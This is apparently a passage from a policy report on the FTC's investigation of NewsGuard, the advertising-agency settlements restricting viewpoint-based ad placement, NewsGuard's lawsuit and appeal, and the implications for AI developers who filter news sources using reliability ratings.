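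In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, a legal order similar to a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts and covered the company's records since its founding in 2018. In March 2026 the FTC refused to cancel it, in a decision written by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson.

The FTC suspected an illegal boycott. Advertisers and advertising agencies normally compete, and each can decide for itself where to advertise. If competitors agree to use the same list and withhold adverts from the same publishers, they may break competition law even if every rating on the list is fair. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson explained that the FTC wanted to know whether rating lists had helped companies coordinate in this way.

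The FTC had 17 such demands outstanding, including some to advertising agencies, trade associations and other raters. A demand to the Global Disinformation Index had 29 parts and covered the same years as NewsGuard's. Ferguson argued that these other organisations had not published NewsGuard's ratings, so the ratings could not be the reason for the whole investigation. The demand to NewsGuard also carried no penalty unless a court enforced it, and NewsGuard had not shown that it had changed anything it published. In January 2026 FTC staff had dropped most of the outstanding requests and narrowed four of the remaining five.

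In November 2024, before becoming chairman, Ferguson accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts". The decision treats such remarks as ordinary statements of what an official intends to investigate. It also presents the investigation as a defence of free speech, on the theory that a secret agreement among advertisers can deprive a publisher of revenue.

The FTC got a chance to restrict the use of such lists when two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, sought to merge. The agency argued that the merger would make collusion easier, and approved it in June 2025 on the condition that the new company not direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. After Newsmax and others commented that the first draft of the order might not achieve its purpose, the FTC widened its definition of these viewpoints that September to include views on "the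 veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". Ferguson pointed out that the order doesn't name NewsGuard and applies equally to similar services.

### NewsGuard's case

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson in February 2026. It argued that the agency was violating the First Amendment by punishing the company for its opinions, and that the demand for records was an unreasonable search under the Fourth. NewsGuard maintains that the government may not correct perceived bias in private speech, even if the bias is real.

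NewsGuard relied heavily on Ferguson's words. In April 2025 he had said that regulators can audit and investigate companies and cost them a lot of money, so the easiest course is "Do what we say". NewsGuard said it had handed over more than 40,000 pages and that its legal costs were approaching 30% of its revenue from brand-safety services. It feared that the FTC wanted its customer list to pressure the customers too.

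NewsGuard also said it had less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools, and argued that this was too little to justify a competition investigation. This is one of its weaker arguments, because a small supplier's list could still help large buyers coordinate, and the FTC's theory concerns the buyers' agreement more than the supplier's size.

The definition in the merger order gives NewsGuard a stronger argument. Rating a site for accuracy means judging whether its reporting is true, so the order treats all such ratings as political. The stated harm was collusion between competitors, but the order also restricts what a single agency may do on its own. The FTC's best answer is that clients can still ask for such ratings. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, later settlements with similar terms let agencies consider publishers' viewpoints when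 a client directs them to.

### The courts

NewsGuard asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the FTC while the case continued. Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al* reports that in March 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich called the agency's demands extremely broad. But the judge doubted that NewsGuard could show irreparable harm, which is harm that a later victory couldn't undo, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*.

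In April the FTC settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the agency told the court the settlement had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made matters worse by cutting it off from more customers. Friedrich denied the injunction because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed.

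The restrictions on NewsGuard's potential customers remained after the withdrawal and then spread, so R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* is too optimistic in treating the withdrawal as a victory for free speech. A sixth company, Havas, later accepted a similar order, and FTC officials announced that all of the "Big Six" advertising agencies were now subject to one. These orders are settlements, so no court has tested the collusion allegations at trial.

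In a similar case, Media Matters, a left-leaning press monitor, did win an injunction in August 2025 against an FTC demand. An appeals court refused that October to suspend the injunction (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). Ferguson said the two cases differed partly because Media Matters had pointed to a specific article as the reason for the alleged retaliation.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard NewsGuard's appeal in October 2026. The judges questioned NewsGuard's attorney about what harm the investigation and merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Even if NewsGuard wins on the injunction, that won't settle whether its ratings are fair.

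None of the orders covers AI companies, and a developer who licenses a list independently is in a different position from competitors who agree on one. But if several AI companies adopted a common list through a trade association, their conduct would look more like what the FTC alleged. The law firm Proskauer's analysis, *FTC Focus Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk*, draws lessons from the settlement for joint industry projects on politically sensitive subjects.

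Political pressure has reached technology companies more directly. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, accusing NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". He asked the companies to list their products that relied on NewsGuard, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. He also suggested that using it could endanger their protection from lawsuits over what users post, according to The Washington Times (2025). A developer might drop an accurate rater to avoid such trouble.

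### Federal policy on neutral and accurate AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving truthful answers, valuing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

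The order doesn't mention source ratings, and its two principles could conflict when applied to them. A developer could argue that removing sites that invent stories helps a model tell the truth, while a critic could point to the large gap between NewsGuard's average scores for left-leaning and right-leaning sites and call the same filter a partisan judgement. If federal buyers used the FTC's definition from the advertising orders, almost any rating of news accuracy would count as political. Disclosure would help the developer, because the order lets suppliers be open about such judgements through documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations.

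The FTC issued a draft policy statement on AI accuracy in July 2026. An executive order of December 2025 had told the agency to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. Policy statements set out how an agency reads existing law and don't create new offences. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

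A developer that filters by source would be at risk mainly if its advertising didn't match its product. It could face a complaint if it promised answers from "the whole web" while hiding thousands of rated sites, or if it advertised "only trusted sources" while letting unrated copies of propaganda through. A plain description, such as "news answers exclude sites that NewsGuard scores below 60", would be much safer.

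### Publishing, appeals, several raters and user choice

The proposed remedies address different parts of the objection.

| Remedy | Shows users the choice | Limits shared errors | Can help after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the list | yes | only if outsiders check it | exposes errors but doesn't repair them |
| Let publishers appeal | no | one site at a time | only at retrieval or in the next model |
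| Combine raters | no | only errors they don't all share | only at retrieval or in the next model |
| Let users choose | yes | yes, if they choose different raters | mainly at retrieval |

**Publishing the list** conflicts with how some raters make money. NewsGuard sells its scores, so a customer who published them all would be giving the product away. NewsGuard lets researchers publish only five example ratings, which is why Lin and colleagues' comparison of 12 sites has gaps in the NewsGuard column. Researchers with a licence can report averages, but their readers can't check the underlying scores. A developer could partly avoid this problem by publishing the domains it deleted without their scores, or by offering a page where anyone can look up a single site. If a rater's contract forbids even that, the developer has a good reason to choose another rater.

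NewsGuard already accepts appeals and asks publishers for comment before it publishes a rating, but it decides appeals against its own ratings. The developer makes other decisions, such as where to set the cut-off and how to treat unrated sites, and publishers can't challenge those unless the developer accepts appeals too. An appeal that succeeds after training finishes doesn't put the site's pages into the model, so developers should notify publishers before a training run and record which version of the list they used.

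Combining raters works best with a cautious rule, such as deleting a site only if every rater fails it. Among Lin and colleagues' example sites, this rule would delete Breitbart and Newsmax but keep Common Dreams, HuffPost and Fox News, on which the raters disagree. It will miss some bad sites, particularly if one rater is lenient. It also needs a provision for sites that only one rater has examined, because otherwise that rater alone could get them deleted.

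**Letting users choose** answers more of the objection than the other remedies do. A search setting could offer several raters, a strict or lenient cut-off, or no ratings at all. This resembles the exception in the advertising settlements, under which clients can still ask for ratings. But most people never change a default, so the developer would still choose for them. Some users would pick whichever rater agrees with their politics, and might then trust its selection more because they chose it. In pretraining, users can't choose which pages to delete unless the developer trains a separate model for each list. A model trained with source labels might allow some choice later, but nobody seems to have tested this with reliability ratings.
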